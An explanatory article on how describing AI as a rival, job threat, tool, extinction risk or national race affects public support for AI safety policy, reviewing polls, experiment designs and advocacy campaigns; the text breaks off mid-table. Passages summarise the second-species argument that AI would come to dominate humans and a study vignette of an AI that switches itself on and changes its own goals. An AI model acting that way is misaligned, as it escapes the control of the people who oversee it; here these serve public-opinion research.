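# Does framing AI as a human competitor raise or lower support for safety policy?

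## The ways of describing AI and how their effects are measured

Researchers who study the framing of artificial intelligence (AI) examine how different descriptions of it change what people think of it and what they want governments to do. Campaigners, company heads and officials describe AI as a rival to humans, a threat to jobs, a tool, a danger to human survival or the object of a race between nations. They often hope to raise or lower support for safety policy, which includes rules, testing requirements, pauses, bans and public spending meant to reduce harm from AI. The choice of description also matters when explaining alignment risk, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers and users did not intend.

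Some advocates think describing AI as a rival to humans builds support for limits on it. Others think talking about everyday harms is more persuasive, and sceptics think the choice of message makes little difference or even backfires.

The effect of describing AI as a competitor depends partly on what "competitor" means. AI can compete with humanity or with a particular worker, and in talk of a race with China the competitor is another country. All three meanings appear in an Associated Press story published by Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). A Minnesota truck driver pictured self-driving trucks running on his interstate day and night, then brought up the film *Terminator*. A Utah science teacher objected to the argument that America has to build AI because China is building it. According to the story, President Trump has resisted a slowdown for that same reason.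 The word can therefore be used to argue for or against limits on AI.

"Support" is just as vague. A person can fear AI, dislike AI companies, favour a testing law, oppose a pause and not consider any of this when voting. Studies often measure one of these and report it as another.

### Frames

A frame is a way of describing an issue that stresses some considerations over others. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) uses an older definition by the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani, who describe a frame as "a central organizing idea or story line" that gives events their meaning. A framing effect is the difference between the answers people give after encountering a frame and the answers they would have given without it.

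Five frames recur in the public argument about AI. The specimen sentences are inventions.

| Frame | What the message does | Specimen |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Presents AI as outperforming, replacing or displacing humans as a group | "AI beats us at one skill after another, and soon it will have no need of us." |
| Job-loss | Stresses AI taking paid work, without presenting AI as a rival in other respects | "AI will take over millions of office jobs in the next five years." |
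| Tool | Presents AI as an instrument that people use and control | "AI is like a power drill: the person holding it decides what it does." |
| Extinction | Warns that AI could end humanity or permanently take away its control | "An AI smarter than all of us could wipe us out." |
| National-race | Presents AI as a contest between countries, usually the United States and China | "If America slows down, China will get there first." |

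Real messages mix these frames. "AI will replace radiologists" is a job-loss message, while "AI understands the human body better than any human does" is a rival message, and a speech may well contain both. A study that tests the whole speech cannot separate their effects. The problem is worse in older research, which sorted messages into broader groups. Brewer and colleagues compared a "social progress" frame, in which technology solves problems and improves life, with a "Pandora's box" frame, in which it runs out of control. The news coverage that researchers file under Pandora's box includes job losses, invasion of privacy and threats to human existence, which span at least two of the five frames above.

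The same frame can support different policy positions. Brewer and colleagues give the example of a public accountability frame, which newspapers used to justify both funding AI research for national security and banning government use of facial recognition. Similarly, someone who hears the rival frame, that machines are overtaking people, might want a ban, want better schools, or buy shares in an AI company.

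*Framing Theory*, an overview of the field, distinguishes equivalency frames, which put logically equivalent content in different words, from emphasis frames, which bring up different considerations. In the classic equivalency test, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, a deadly disease threatens 600 people, and a programme is described either as saving 200 of them or as letting 400 die. Because the facts are identical, any difference in the answers comes from the wording. The five AI frames are all emphasis frames. A respondent who reads that AI outperforms doctors may be responding to the emphasis or may have learned something new, and a standard experiment does not separate these two effects.

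### What studies count as support

Many experiments measure only perceived threat, which is not the same as an opinion about policy. Psychologists divide it into realistic threat, which concerns a group's jobs, resources or physical safety, and identity threat, which concerns what makes the group distinct or valuable. A machine that writes a better symphony than any living composer could raise identity threat among people whose salaries are safe. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) measures feelings and policy views separately. In August 2026, half of Americans said they were worried about AI and 30% said they were angry, while 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Anger had risen from 19% in late 2024, but that increase doesn't show how much support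 for regulation changed.

People who feel threatened by AI might still not support safety policy. One reason is fatalism. The truck driver who brought up *Terminator* also told Fortune, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Another is the belief that somebody is already dealing with the problem. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical analysis of survey answers, found that support for legal requirements depended largely on whether people thought existing EU policy was adequate. Interest in AI and looking up information about it made people more aware of EU rules but did not directly increase their support for policy. A message that makes people more interested in AI could therefore leave their views on regulation unchanged.

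Attitude toward AI development is another separate outcome. Questions used to measure it include whether AI is moving too fast, whether it will do more good than harm, and whether government should fund AI research.

A person may support one AI safety policy and oppose another. Regulation lets development continue under rules, a pause stops some of it for a time or until a condition is met, and a ban forbids it. Safety spending requires public money, while rules on companies mostly do not, at least not visibly. In a survey by the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. The gap is modest, but both figures come from the same respondents, so a campaigner who wants a pause cannot cite the higher figure as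 support for one.

Willingness to act means willingness to sign a petition, call a legislator, give money or change a vote, all of which demand more of respondents than ticking a box in a survey. Salience is how important people consider an issue relative to others. It matters politically because legislators can ignore a view that 80% of voters hold if almost none of them base their vote on it. A frame might raise salience without changing opinions, in which case a study that measured only opinions would find no effect.

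The most damaging mistake here is to confuse opposing AI with supporting safety policy. Brewer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bingaman and others (2021), in which people who saw a social progress frame expressed more support for AI than people who saw a Pandora's box frame. The experiment measured support for AI, so it doesn't show that frightening messages increase demand for safeguards. A respondent who turns against AI after such a message might want strict testing laws, but might equally want government to stay out entirely and fund neither laboratories nor inspectors. Much safety work is itself AI research, so a message that lowers support for AI research could also lower support for funding safety work. People who are enthusiastic about AI can also favor strict rules, since someone who uses it all day has a strong interest in its working properly. In the Rutgers data,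 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI.

Some people also expect both harm and benefit from AI. *Public Attitudes on AI* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026) reports that 69.5% of Americans said that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% said that it will have valuable ones. Those shares add up to 121%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them expected both. More Americans thought AI would make life better for the average person (45.4%) than worse (34.9%). A single scale from "against AI" to "for AI" doesn't capture mixed views well, and a frame that reminds people of only the harms or only the benefits can change their answers without changing their beliefs.

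### Study designs

An ordinary opinion poll asks everyone the same questions, so it can measure opinion but cannot show what caused it. In a March survey of 2,500 adults, CBS News (2026) found that people who expect AI to reduce jobs were more likely to want government to restrict it. Fear of job loss may produce the wish for restriction, in which case a job-loss frame should raise support for restriction. But a general distrust of technology companies may produce both the fear and the wish, in which case the frame would have no effect.

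Researchers usually separate these with a randomised experiment. They recruit a sample and randomly assign one group to read, for example, a paragraph with the rival frame, while a control group reads nothing or a neutral text. Everyone then answers the same policy questions. Because random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, the difference between their average answers estimates the effect of the paragraph. The control group is essential for interpreting the result. If the social progress readers in the Bingaman experiment ended up more favourable to AI than the Pandora's box readers, we could not tell from that gap alone whether one message encouraged people or the other put them off.

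The design tends to give more certainty about causes at the expense of realism. Participants read one message once, usually with more attention than they would give it on a phone, and answer within minutes. Outside the survey, people encounter competing frames. In coverage of AI between March and October 2020, Brewer and colleagues counted social progress frames in 55% of items and Pandora's box frames in 33%, so most readers met both. In *Real, but Limited*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of framing effects in politics generally, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) found that the effects exist but are limited.

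A question-wording split is a smaller experiment in which a random half of the sample gets one version of a question and the other half gets another. It isolates the effect of the wording on the answers, which is useful for catching a loaded poll, but it doesn't test a message that people might remember afterwards. Answer options matter as much as adjectives. The AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, reports in its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) that support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the question offered standards as an alternative. The 57% figure therefore partly reflects the lack of a third choice.

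In a conjoint experiment, people choose between policies whose features vary at random. One proposal might combine mandatory testing with a national regulator, and the other voluntary testing with an international one. From thousands of these choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers a proposal's appeal. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) used this method in seven countries. The design is good at showing which policies people prefer when they have to make trade-offs, but it can measure the effect of a frame only if researchers also vary the message that respondents read beforehand. Because respondents must choose one proposal, their choices also don't show whether they dislike both.

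One of two cheaper tools that campaigns use is the MaxDiff test. People see a small set of messages, pick the most and least compelling, and repeat this with other sets until the researchers can rank the whole list. This is a quick way to choose between, for instance, a warning about jobs and one about children. But the ranking is relative, so one message will come first even if all of them are useless. Respondents are also judging how compelling a message is, which may have little to do with whether it changes their minds, since people can find a message compelling because they already agree with it.

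In a dial test, participants turn a dial or move a slider to show their approval while they watch a speech or advertisement. Researchers can see when approval rises or falls, which helps speechwriters decide what to cut. Dial tests usually have no control group, and they record reactions to the video, so a dip during a passage on extinction may mean that viewers reject the claim or that they accept it and find it horrible.

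### How large an effect a study can detect

Chance alone makes two groups differ a little, so an experiment can only detect effects that stand out from this noise. By convention, researchers set the test so that a frame with no effect would produce a false alarm 5% of the time (the significance level). They also want an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists (the power). For two groups of equal size *n*, where a share *p* of the control group supports the policy, the smallest shift that meets both conditions is roughly

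2.8 × √(2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, from the 5% significance level, and 0.84, from the 80% power. Suppose half of respondents favour a testing law. With 1,000 people per group, the formula gives 0.063, so the study can reliably detect a shift of about 6 points, from 50% to 56%. With 250 per group, it gives 0.125, or about 12 points. Halving the detectable shift takes four times as many people, and detecting a 3-point shift takes about 4,400 per group.

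If a study with 250 people per group finds "no significant effect", the true effect could still be 5 points in either direction, which is large enough to matter in a close vote. Small studies can also exaggerate effects. In a study of this size, a difference must reach about 9 points to count as significant. If the true effect is 3 points, the study will usually find no significant effect, and when it does find one, its estimate will be at least three times the true size and may be in the wrong direction.

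Claims about subgroups need more people than claims about the whole sample. To show that a frame works better on Republicans than on Democrats, researchers have to compare two effects, each with its own random error. With 1,000 people per experimental group, half from each party, they can reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more between the two effects.

Pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population, and this weighting also adds noise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's June–July survey on AI (2026) had 1,320 respondents and a design effect of 1.67, so it was about as informative as a simple random sample of 790. The same design effect would raise the 6-point threshold in the example to about 8 points.

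### The American baseline and the ceiling

Americans were already wary of AI in the autumn of 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. The poll ran on September 24–28, was published on October 8, and had a margin of error of 2.9 points. It found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter were content with the pace. About 8 in 10 called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect American workers.

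The 64% looks reliable, since Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63% in February. However, 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, while the answers AP-NORC reported add up to nearly 100% without an undecided group. The other answers differ more between the polls. In Pew's, 19% were content with the pace and 2% thought it too slow. The most likely explanation is that undecided people choose something other than "too fast" when pressed for an answer, but this is a guess because the polls were seven months apart. Support for regulation starts even higher. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025.

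When support is already this high, a message can raise it only so far, a limit called a ceiling effect. If 80% of a control group wants AI under human control, no frame can add more than 20 points. The remaining 20% are presumably the hardest to persuade, since they have heard the same news as everyone else. By the formula above, the smallest detectable shift with 1,000 people per group is about 5 points, which requires persuading one in four of the unconvinced. If support starts at 50%, a detectable shift requires persuading only one in eight. An experiment on a popular policy can therefore easily find no effect from a frame that would have raised support for a contested one.

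Ceiling effects can also make a message seem to work better on one party when it persuades the unconvinced in both at the same rate. In Labow's figures, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans say AI is developing too fast. If a message persuaded one in ten of the unconvinced in each party, agreement would rise by 2.4 points among Democrats and 4.6 among Republicans. Researchers with a large enough sample would conclude that the message works almost twice as well on Republicans.

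The limit depends on the policy, however. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published on September 18, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but that the public wanted to slow development, not stop it. Support for slowing AI is therefore already near the top of the scale, while support for stopping it has much more room to rise, so studies of the two policies could reach opposite conclusions about the same frame. A national-race frame could also still persuade many people, since only about half of adults in the AP-NORC poll gave high importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

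High importance ratings do not establish salience, because respondents can rate human control, jobs and the economy all "very important". Asking them to rank AI against health care or prices would force a choice. A message about AI might still raise its rank considerably, even when support for regulation is near its maximum.

When 80% of people already support a safety policy, a reassuring message can lower support by far more than an alarming one can raise it. An experiment that compares framing AI as a tool with framing it as an extinction risk may find a larger effect for the tool frame for that reason alone. People in the control group have also seen years of films and headlines about machines taking over, so the experiment measures the effect of hearing that warning once more.

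## The view that presenting AI as a rival builds support for limits

People who favour the rival frame think it reaches more of the public than narrower warnings do. Warnings about job losses mainly concern workers, and warnings about chatbots and children mainly concern parents, but the claim that machines are overtaking humans concerns everyone, including retired people who have never used a chatbot. They also think the rival frame leads more directly to support for limits on AI itself, because retraining might satisfy someone who fears unemployment but does little to reassure someone who fears that machines will soon do everything better than people and stop taking instructions.

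### From group threat to policy

The psychology behind this view comes from intergroup threat theory, which Walter Stephan and Cookie White Stephan developed to explain prejudice between human groups. People divide themselves and others into an ingroup ("us") and outgroups ("them"). When they think an outgroup endangers their own group, they feel fear and anger and become more willing to act against the outgroup or support measures that restrict it. These reactions depend on perceived danger, so a false alarm can have the same effect as a real threat.

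The theory's realistic threats cover most of what people fear from AI. *Exploring the Motivation Behind Discrimination and Stigmatization Related to COVID-19* quotes the founders' definition, which includes threats "to the very existence of the ingroup" as well as to its economic and political power and its members' health. Mass unemployment and human extinction therefore both count as realistic threats. Identity threats, which the founders call symbolic, were originally threats to a group's values and worldview. Researchers who study AI extend them to include threats to human uniqueness.

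Stephan and Stephan (2016), in *Intergroup Threats*, list aggression and discrimination among the common results of perceived threat. Discrimination against AI could take the form of a testing law or a pause, so AI safety advocates might hope to use this psychology for a good purpose. But Stephan and Stephan also argue that threat makes people think less effectively, so a frightened public might support whichever policy sounds toughest. Most of the research behind intergroup threat theory is correlational, comes from Western countries and concerns human groups.

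This view depends most on whether making AI seem more threatening increases support for limits. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this. Its three experiments varied whether Americans read that an imaginary assistant called Corion acted autonomously. In the autonomous version, Corion could switch itself on and change its own goals, and had recently switched from doing maths to reading about wind. Participants then rated how harmful AI in general was and how much they supported bans on advanced AI. In all three experiments, the autonomous version raised perceived harm but had no detectable effect on support for bans. Yet people who perceived more harm tended to support bans more, with correlations of .45 to .58 across the study (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

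This seems to count against the view, but the experiments were too small to settle the matter. In the largest, with 1,451 people, the autonomous version raised perceived harm by only about 0.1 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary). Even if the correlation between perceived harm and support for bans were entirely causal, support would have risen by only about 0.06 standard deviations, and an experiment of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.15 or more. Corion is also a poor example of a rival, since it doesn't outperform or displace anyone. And the bans included one on AI-enhanced humans, which is quite different from a testing law.

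### Whether machines count as "them"

The theory applies to AI only if people see machines as something like a group. Outperforming people isn't enough, since pocket calculators beat everyone at arithmetic and people don't see them as an outgroup. Wang and Peng (2023), in *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, argue that an outgroup has to be similar enough and close enough to invite comparison. For example, people compare a university's football team with a rival university's football team, not with its baseball team. For AI, similarity means how humanlike it seems, and closeness means how near people think it is to human-level performance. Both could rise as AI improves, so the rival frame might work better now than ten years ago.

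Wang and Peng surveyed Chinese adults and found that those with more AI experience identified more strongly with humankind, relative to their identification with fellow Chinese. In a sample of 981, the relationship held after they accounted for perceived threats from AI, education, age, gender and experience abroad. This fits the idea that AI makes people think of themselves as humans first. But the study was correlational, so the reason may be that cosmopolitan people use more AI. It also measured attachment to humanity, which people can feel without being hostile to machines or supporting any policy.

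Other researchers have applied the theory's questionnaires to AI with little change. *Did Artificial Intelligence Invade Humans?* adapts a measure that earlier studies used for perceived threats from immigrants and ethnic minorities. For example, respondents rate how much they agree that medical AI will make it harder for medical graduates to find jobs. People can agree with that without regarding AI as a group, just as they might agree that a recession will make jobs harder to find.

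How threatening AI seems may depend more on its perceived independence and interests than on its ability. In *Suspicious of AI?*, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people to rate AI's abilities on a scale from far worse than humans to far better. The ratings had almost no relation to how much people thought AI threatened society (a correlation of .05). Perceived threat was higher among people who thought AI could operate without human help (.28) and lower among those who thought its interests matched those of humans (−.28). These results count against a rival frame that only lists the tasks at which AI beats people. A message that AI acts independently and has different interests from humans might work better.

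But presenting AI as a rival could also encourage conspiracy theories about it. In experiments using shopping and banking scenarios, Zhao and colleagues found that describing AI as more autonomous, or as less aligned with its users' interests, increased belief in such theories. The shopping experiment gave similar results in the United States and China. The theories include AI plotting to control humanity, and governments and companies using AI to spy on people. Someone who believes that the government secretly uses AI for surveillance may not want the same government to regulate it.

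Many people already see other people as the main danger. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published on September 30, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But computer scientist Brian O'Neill, commenting on the results for the university, said they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. For these respondents, the rival may be criminals, companies or foreign governments equipped with AI.

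### The second-species argument

The rival frame also has a philosophical version, which compares AI to a new species. AI Impacts, a research group that catalogues arguments about AI risk, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because they are better at thinking and coordinating.
2. If another species appeared with greater abilities, it would come to dominate humans in the same way.
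3. AI will in effect be such a species.
4. Therefore AI will dominate humans.

AI Impacts lists the philosophers Joe Carlsmith and Nick Bostrom, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among those who have discussed the argument favourably. Part of its appeal is that it needs no technical knowledge. Most people know that gorillas are faring badly, and few think the cause is human hatred of them.

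The main objection is that intelligence does not decide which species prevail. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, point out that plants helped cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian by changing the atmosphere, and that many of the species they wiped out were probably more intelligent than plants. They describe species as a web of mutual dependence, with no top or bottom. One species can destroy another by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and they argue that AI does none of these. It depends on people for electricity, chips and maintenance, so a superintelligent AI would have reason to keep people around. AI Impacts adds that elephants are far more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them.

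The objection refutes the general law that the more intelligent species always wins, but it does less to weaken the conclusion about AI. Richards and colleagues grant that an AI might not need humans if mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories all ran without them, so their point about dependence holds only until then. They also argue mostly against extinction, while the second-species argument concludes that AI would dominate. AI could dominate humans while still depending on them, just as humans depend on cattle but largely control how they live.

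A more serious gap is that the argument has no premise about AI's goals. A vastly more able "species" that shared human goals might be welcome. AI Impacts lists a separate argument that fills this gap by adding that humans won't work out how to give AI systems goals compatible with human welfare. That claim is central to alignment risk, and it may also be the more alarming one if Zhao and colleagues are right about what people find threatening.

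### Who uses the rival frame

The Future of Life Institute is paying for advertising that presents AI as a rival to workers. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced the campaign, Protect What's Human, on February 9. The campaign could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Its advertising praises the hands that built America and contrasts the tools that made workers faster with a machine that "can't take pride in a hard day's work". The threat it describes is an identity threat more than a realistic one, since it concerns pride and purpose rather than wages.

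The campaign, though, mostly presents the companies as the opponent. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chief executive, accused Silicon Valley corporations of building technology "designed not to help us, but to replace us". He also mentioned lost jobs and AI's influence on young people, and the announcement quotes a mother who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The campaign therefore combines the rival frame with job loss, child safety and anger at large companies. If support for regulation rises in the five states, the increase alone won't show which part of the message was responsible.

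In March 2026 a broad coalition followed with the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a set of principles for keeping people in charge of AI. Its endorsers include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama. The coalition fits the view, because a threat to all humans ought to unite people who otherwise disagree. But the declaration also covers children, monopolies and legal liability, which gives each endorser a separate reason to sign.

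The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) tested the declaration's principles on 1,004 likely voters on February 19–20. Asked to choose between two visions, 80% of respondents chose AI that serves people without replacing them, and 10% chose AI that progresses fast with few heavy rules. Most Harris voters (89%) and Trump voters (73%) chose the first vision.

Besides promising not to replace people, Statement A called for keeping humans in charge, preventing concentrated power, protecting children and relationships, strengthening privacy rights and holding companies accountable. Someone who cared only about privacy would have chosen it. Statement B left safety mainly to engineering and real-world testing, and let market competition determine what works. Neither statement mentioned possible drawbacks of limits, such as slower medical research, and neither matched the views of people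 who wanted both fast progress and strong privacy.

The poll also asked about some of the promises separately. On human control, 77% wanted people to decide what to delegate and be able to stop AI systems, while 11% preferred giving AI more independence. The 3-point difference from 80% is within the poll's 4.7-point margin of error, so there is no sign that the promise about replacement added much. The AP-NORC poll that Fortune covered found about as much support for human control without offering a choice between two packages. The high support is probably genuine, but it doesn't depend on telling people that AI will replace them.

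### Polls that describe AI as better than people

Other polls come closer to the rival frame because their questions describe AI's superiority. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a summer 2025 survey of 1,509 American adults. Of those surveyed, 67% supported a temporary halt, pending tougher rules, to the development of AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks", while 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure.

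In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* found that 64% of 2,000 adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. A year later, the same pollster, Bryson Gillette, surveyed 1,000 registered voters, defining superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The 2025 figure includes people who would accept the technology once it is safe, so the lower 2026 figure doesn't show that opposition has weakened.

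Support is also high for an actual bill. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that in a 2026 poll by the firm Data for Progress, 68% of likely voters supported a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and 25% opposed it. The bill would pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator sets rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. Voters gave a single answer covering both measures, so the result doesn't separate support for one from support for the other.

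None of these results shows a framing effect, because no poll gave a comparison group a different description. The phrase "outperform humans" may have contributed to Verasight's 67%, but the words "temporary" and "some experts have proposed", or respondents' existing opinions, may have contributed just as much.

The nearest thing to a comparison is in the full report of the 2025 survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). All respondents read about "expert-level" AI, which performs as well as skilled humans, and about superhuman AI, which can "anticipate and outmaneuver human organizations". Opposition to development under current conditions was 57% for expert-level AI and 64% for superhuman AI, and the share who said "never" was 17% and 30%, respectively. People do seem to object more to AI that surpasses them than to AI that only matches them. But these are different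 technologies, and respondents may have judged correctly that superhuman AI is more dangerous. The descriptions also differed in tone, with critics warning of "significant" risks from expert-level AI and "extreme" risks from superhuman AI.

The institute's summary lists "replacement" and "extinction" as top reasons not to develop advanced AI. In the survey, 65% of respondents considered the replacement of human decision-making a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 66% said the same of possible extinction. But the concentration of power also scored 65%, and the lowest of the six reasons scored 61%. These scores are so close that they give a campaigner little basis for presenting AI as a rival rather than warning about powerful companies.

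### What the view predicts

If presenting AI as a rival builds support for limits, people randomly assigned to read that AI is outperforming and displacing humans should support a specific safety policy more than a control group does. They should also support it more than people who read a neutral description of the same abilities, because otherwise the rivalry framing would be unnecessary.

If this psychological explanation is right, the effect should be larger among people who identify strongly with humankind, and retired people should respond about as much as workers. If only people who fear for their own jobs respond, the message is working as a job-loss frame. Support should also rise more for limits on powerful AI, such as a pause, than for privacy rules.

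Few researchers have tested anything like this view, though one experiment used videos of robots and another study put the second-species argument to members of the public. A ban on building superintelligence would make a good test, since 58% of voters in the 2026 poll opposed building it, which leaves room for an increase. Detecting a 5-point increase would take about 1,530 people per group. If an experiment of that size made people feel much more threatened but left support for the ban unchanged, it would contradict the view's claim that feeling threatened leads people to support limits.

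## The view that everyday harms persuade better

Other advocates of limits on AI think that a threat to all of humanity is too remote to move many people, and that campaigns should begin with harms people can picture in their own homes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They believe AI could cause human extinction and want policies to prevent it, but argue that warnings about jobs and children will get more people to act than warnings about extinction will. They hope the rules people demand for everyday reasons will also reduce the risk of extinction.

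They criticize the extinction frame and don't separately discuss the framing of AI as a human competitor. Part of their argument still applies to that framing, because a contest between machines and humankind is also hard to relate to one's own life.

Trippenbach and colleagues note that the public broadly favours strong regulation but ranks AI low among political issues. They argue that lobbyists and officials decide issues that voters pay little attention to, which in the United States would probably mean weak AI rules. They therefore look for messages that make people sign petitions and contact their representatives.

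### Why extinction may fail to mobilise people

Trippenbach and colleagues think one obstacle is that people avoid thinking about death. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and that they protect themselves by dismissing the reminder and clinging to what they already believe. A slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may therefore get people's attention but fail to hold it.

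People also underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every six months grows 64-fold in three years, but a person who expects it to keep growing by the same amount as in the first six months will predict only sevenfold growth. People who warn about extinction often assume that AI systems will speed up the development of their successors, and their timetable sounds absurd to someone with this bias.

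The remaining obstacle is a lack of personal relevance. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they connect it with themselves (the self-reference effect). Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and most people's idea of one comes from films. But a parent can easily imagine losing a child, and Trippenbach and colleagues think this explains the strong public reaction to the suicides of teenagers who had been talking to chatbots.

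Proponents of this view cite Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk, but remained very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when news spread of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. The timing suggests a link, but a burst of searches after one news story doesn't show that the story made people want regulation.

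Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect responses to warnings about AI. Their claim that thoughts of death make people turn away is the least convincing. In a footnote, they explain that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. But if the claim about death were right, such memories should have made the film easier to reject. The explanation works only if personal relevance matters more than the fear of death. The stories about teenage suicides are also about death, and people did not turn away from them.

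People who choose to hear about extinction don't seem to reject the message either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who answered the same questions before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who had known little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. But all the participants had chosen to attend, and there was no control group.

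The essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* urges advocates to speak bluntly and supports this with more anecdotal evidence. Its author's team approached well-connected people they barely knew about a book on AI danger, and almost all took the subject seriously. This is weak evidence of how an ordinary voter would react to an advertisement.

Underestimating exponential growth should weaken warnings about jobs too, because someone who can't imagine how fast AI will improve may also think their own job is safe for decades. The case for everyday harms therefore depends mostly on personal relevance, and the self-reference effect was originally a finding about memory rather than politics.

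### What people already worry about

The argument is based on a survey reported in the Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). In June 2025 the foundation, a campaigning non-profit where Trippenbach and Scala work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It found that 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about AI causing mass unemployment. Among parents, 52% said they would worry if their child became friends with an AI. People who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with the current rules by three to one.

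Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should connect AI to the problems people already care about. Their advice is plausible, but the survey doesn't show that it works. Someone who blames AI for unemployment might want better unemployment benefits and have no interest in rules for AI companies.

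The survey may not even show that everyday harms worry people more. Trippenbach and colleagues cite it among polls in which around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI, which would be about as many as worry about relationships and jobs. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur who agrees with their advice, puts the figure in the foundation's survey at 36%, down from 67% two years earlier. If the 60% figure is right, campaigners have little reason to choose between these topics based on how many people worry about them.

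AI's low ranking may also be out of date. In *AI becomes a top global concern*, Zhang and Johnson report a 2026 poll by the research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. The two polls don't necessarily conflict, because people may expect AI to become a serious problem without considering it one today. But if AI is now a leading concern, campaigners have less need to attach it to other issues.

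Worry about jobs remains widespread. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten people in the UK were worried about AI's economic impacts. Futurion's *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* (2026), which surveyed 2,013 Swedes in March, found more pessimism about AI and unemployment than Seismic had found in the other five countries. Swedish women were more pessimistic than men about AI's effect on almost everything except unemployment, where both were equally pessimistic. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that Europeans are more relaxed about AI at work partly because they have stronger labour protections, but Sweden's unions and retraining programmes don't seem to have reassured Swedes.

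Trippenbach and colleagues also used the five-country survey to look for people whom campaigns could mobilise easily. They sorted respondents into 20 groups using 15 questions, each asking respondents to place themselves between two opposed statements. They recommend starting with "Tech-Positive Urbanites", who use AI a lot and fear for their jobs, and "World Guardians", who are older and more affluent, and vote and sign petitions more than most. They picked these two groups because people in them were worried about AI and politically active, but did not test how either group responds to different messages.

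The World Guardians also don't fit well with a theory based on personal relevance. They feel their own jobs are fairly safe, yet they are almost twice as likely as others to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations. At least some of the people most likely to act seem to care about harms that won't affect them personally.

### The message test

On October 20 and 21, 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people in the United States. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. The researchers kept the messages similar in length and weighted the results by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. Using the MaxDiff method, they asked each respondent 15 questions, each with four randomly chosen messages.

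A simple way to score a message in a MaxDiff test is to take the number of times people picked it as most compelling, subtract the number of times they picked it as least compelling, and divide by the number of times they saw it. In the invented example below, 1,000 people each see the same four messages once.

| Invented message | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
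| "AI could take your job." | 400 | 150 | +0.25 |
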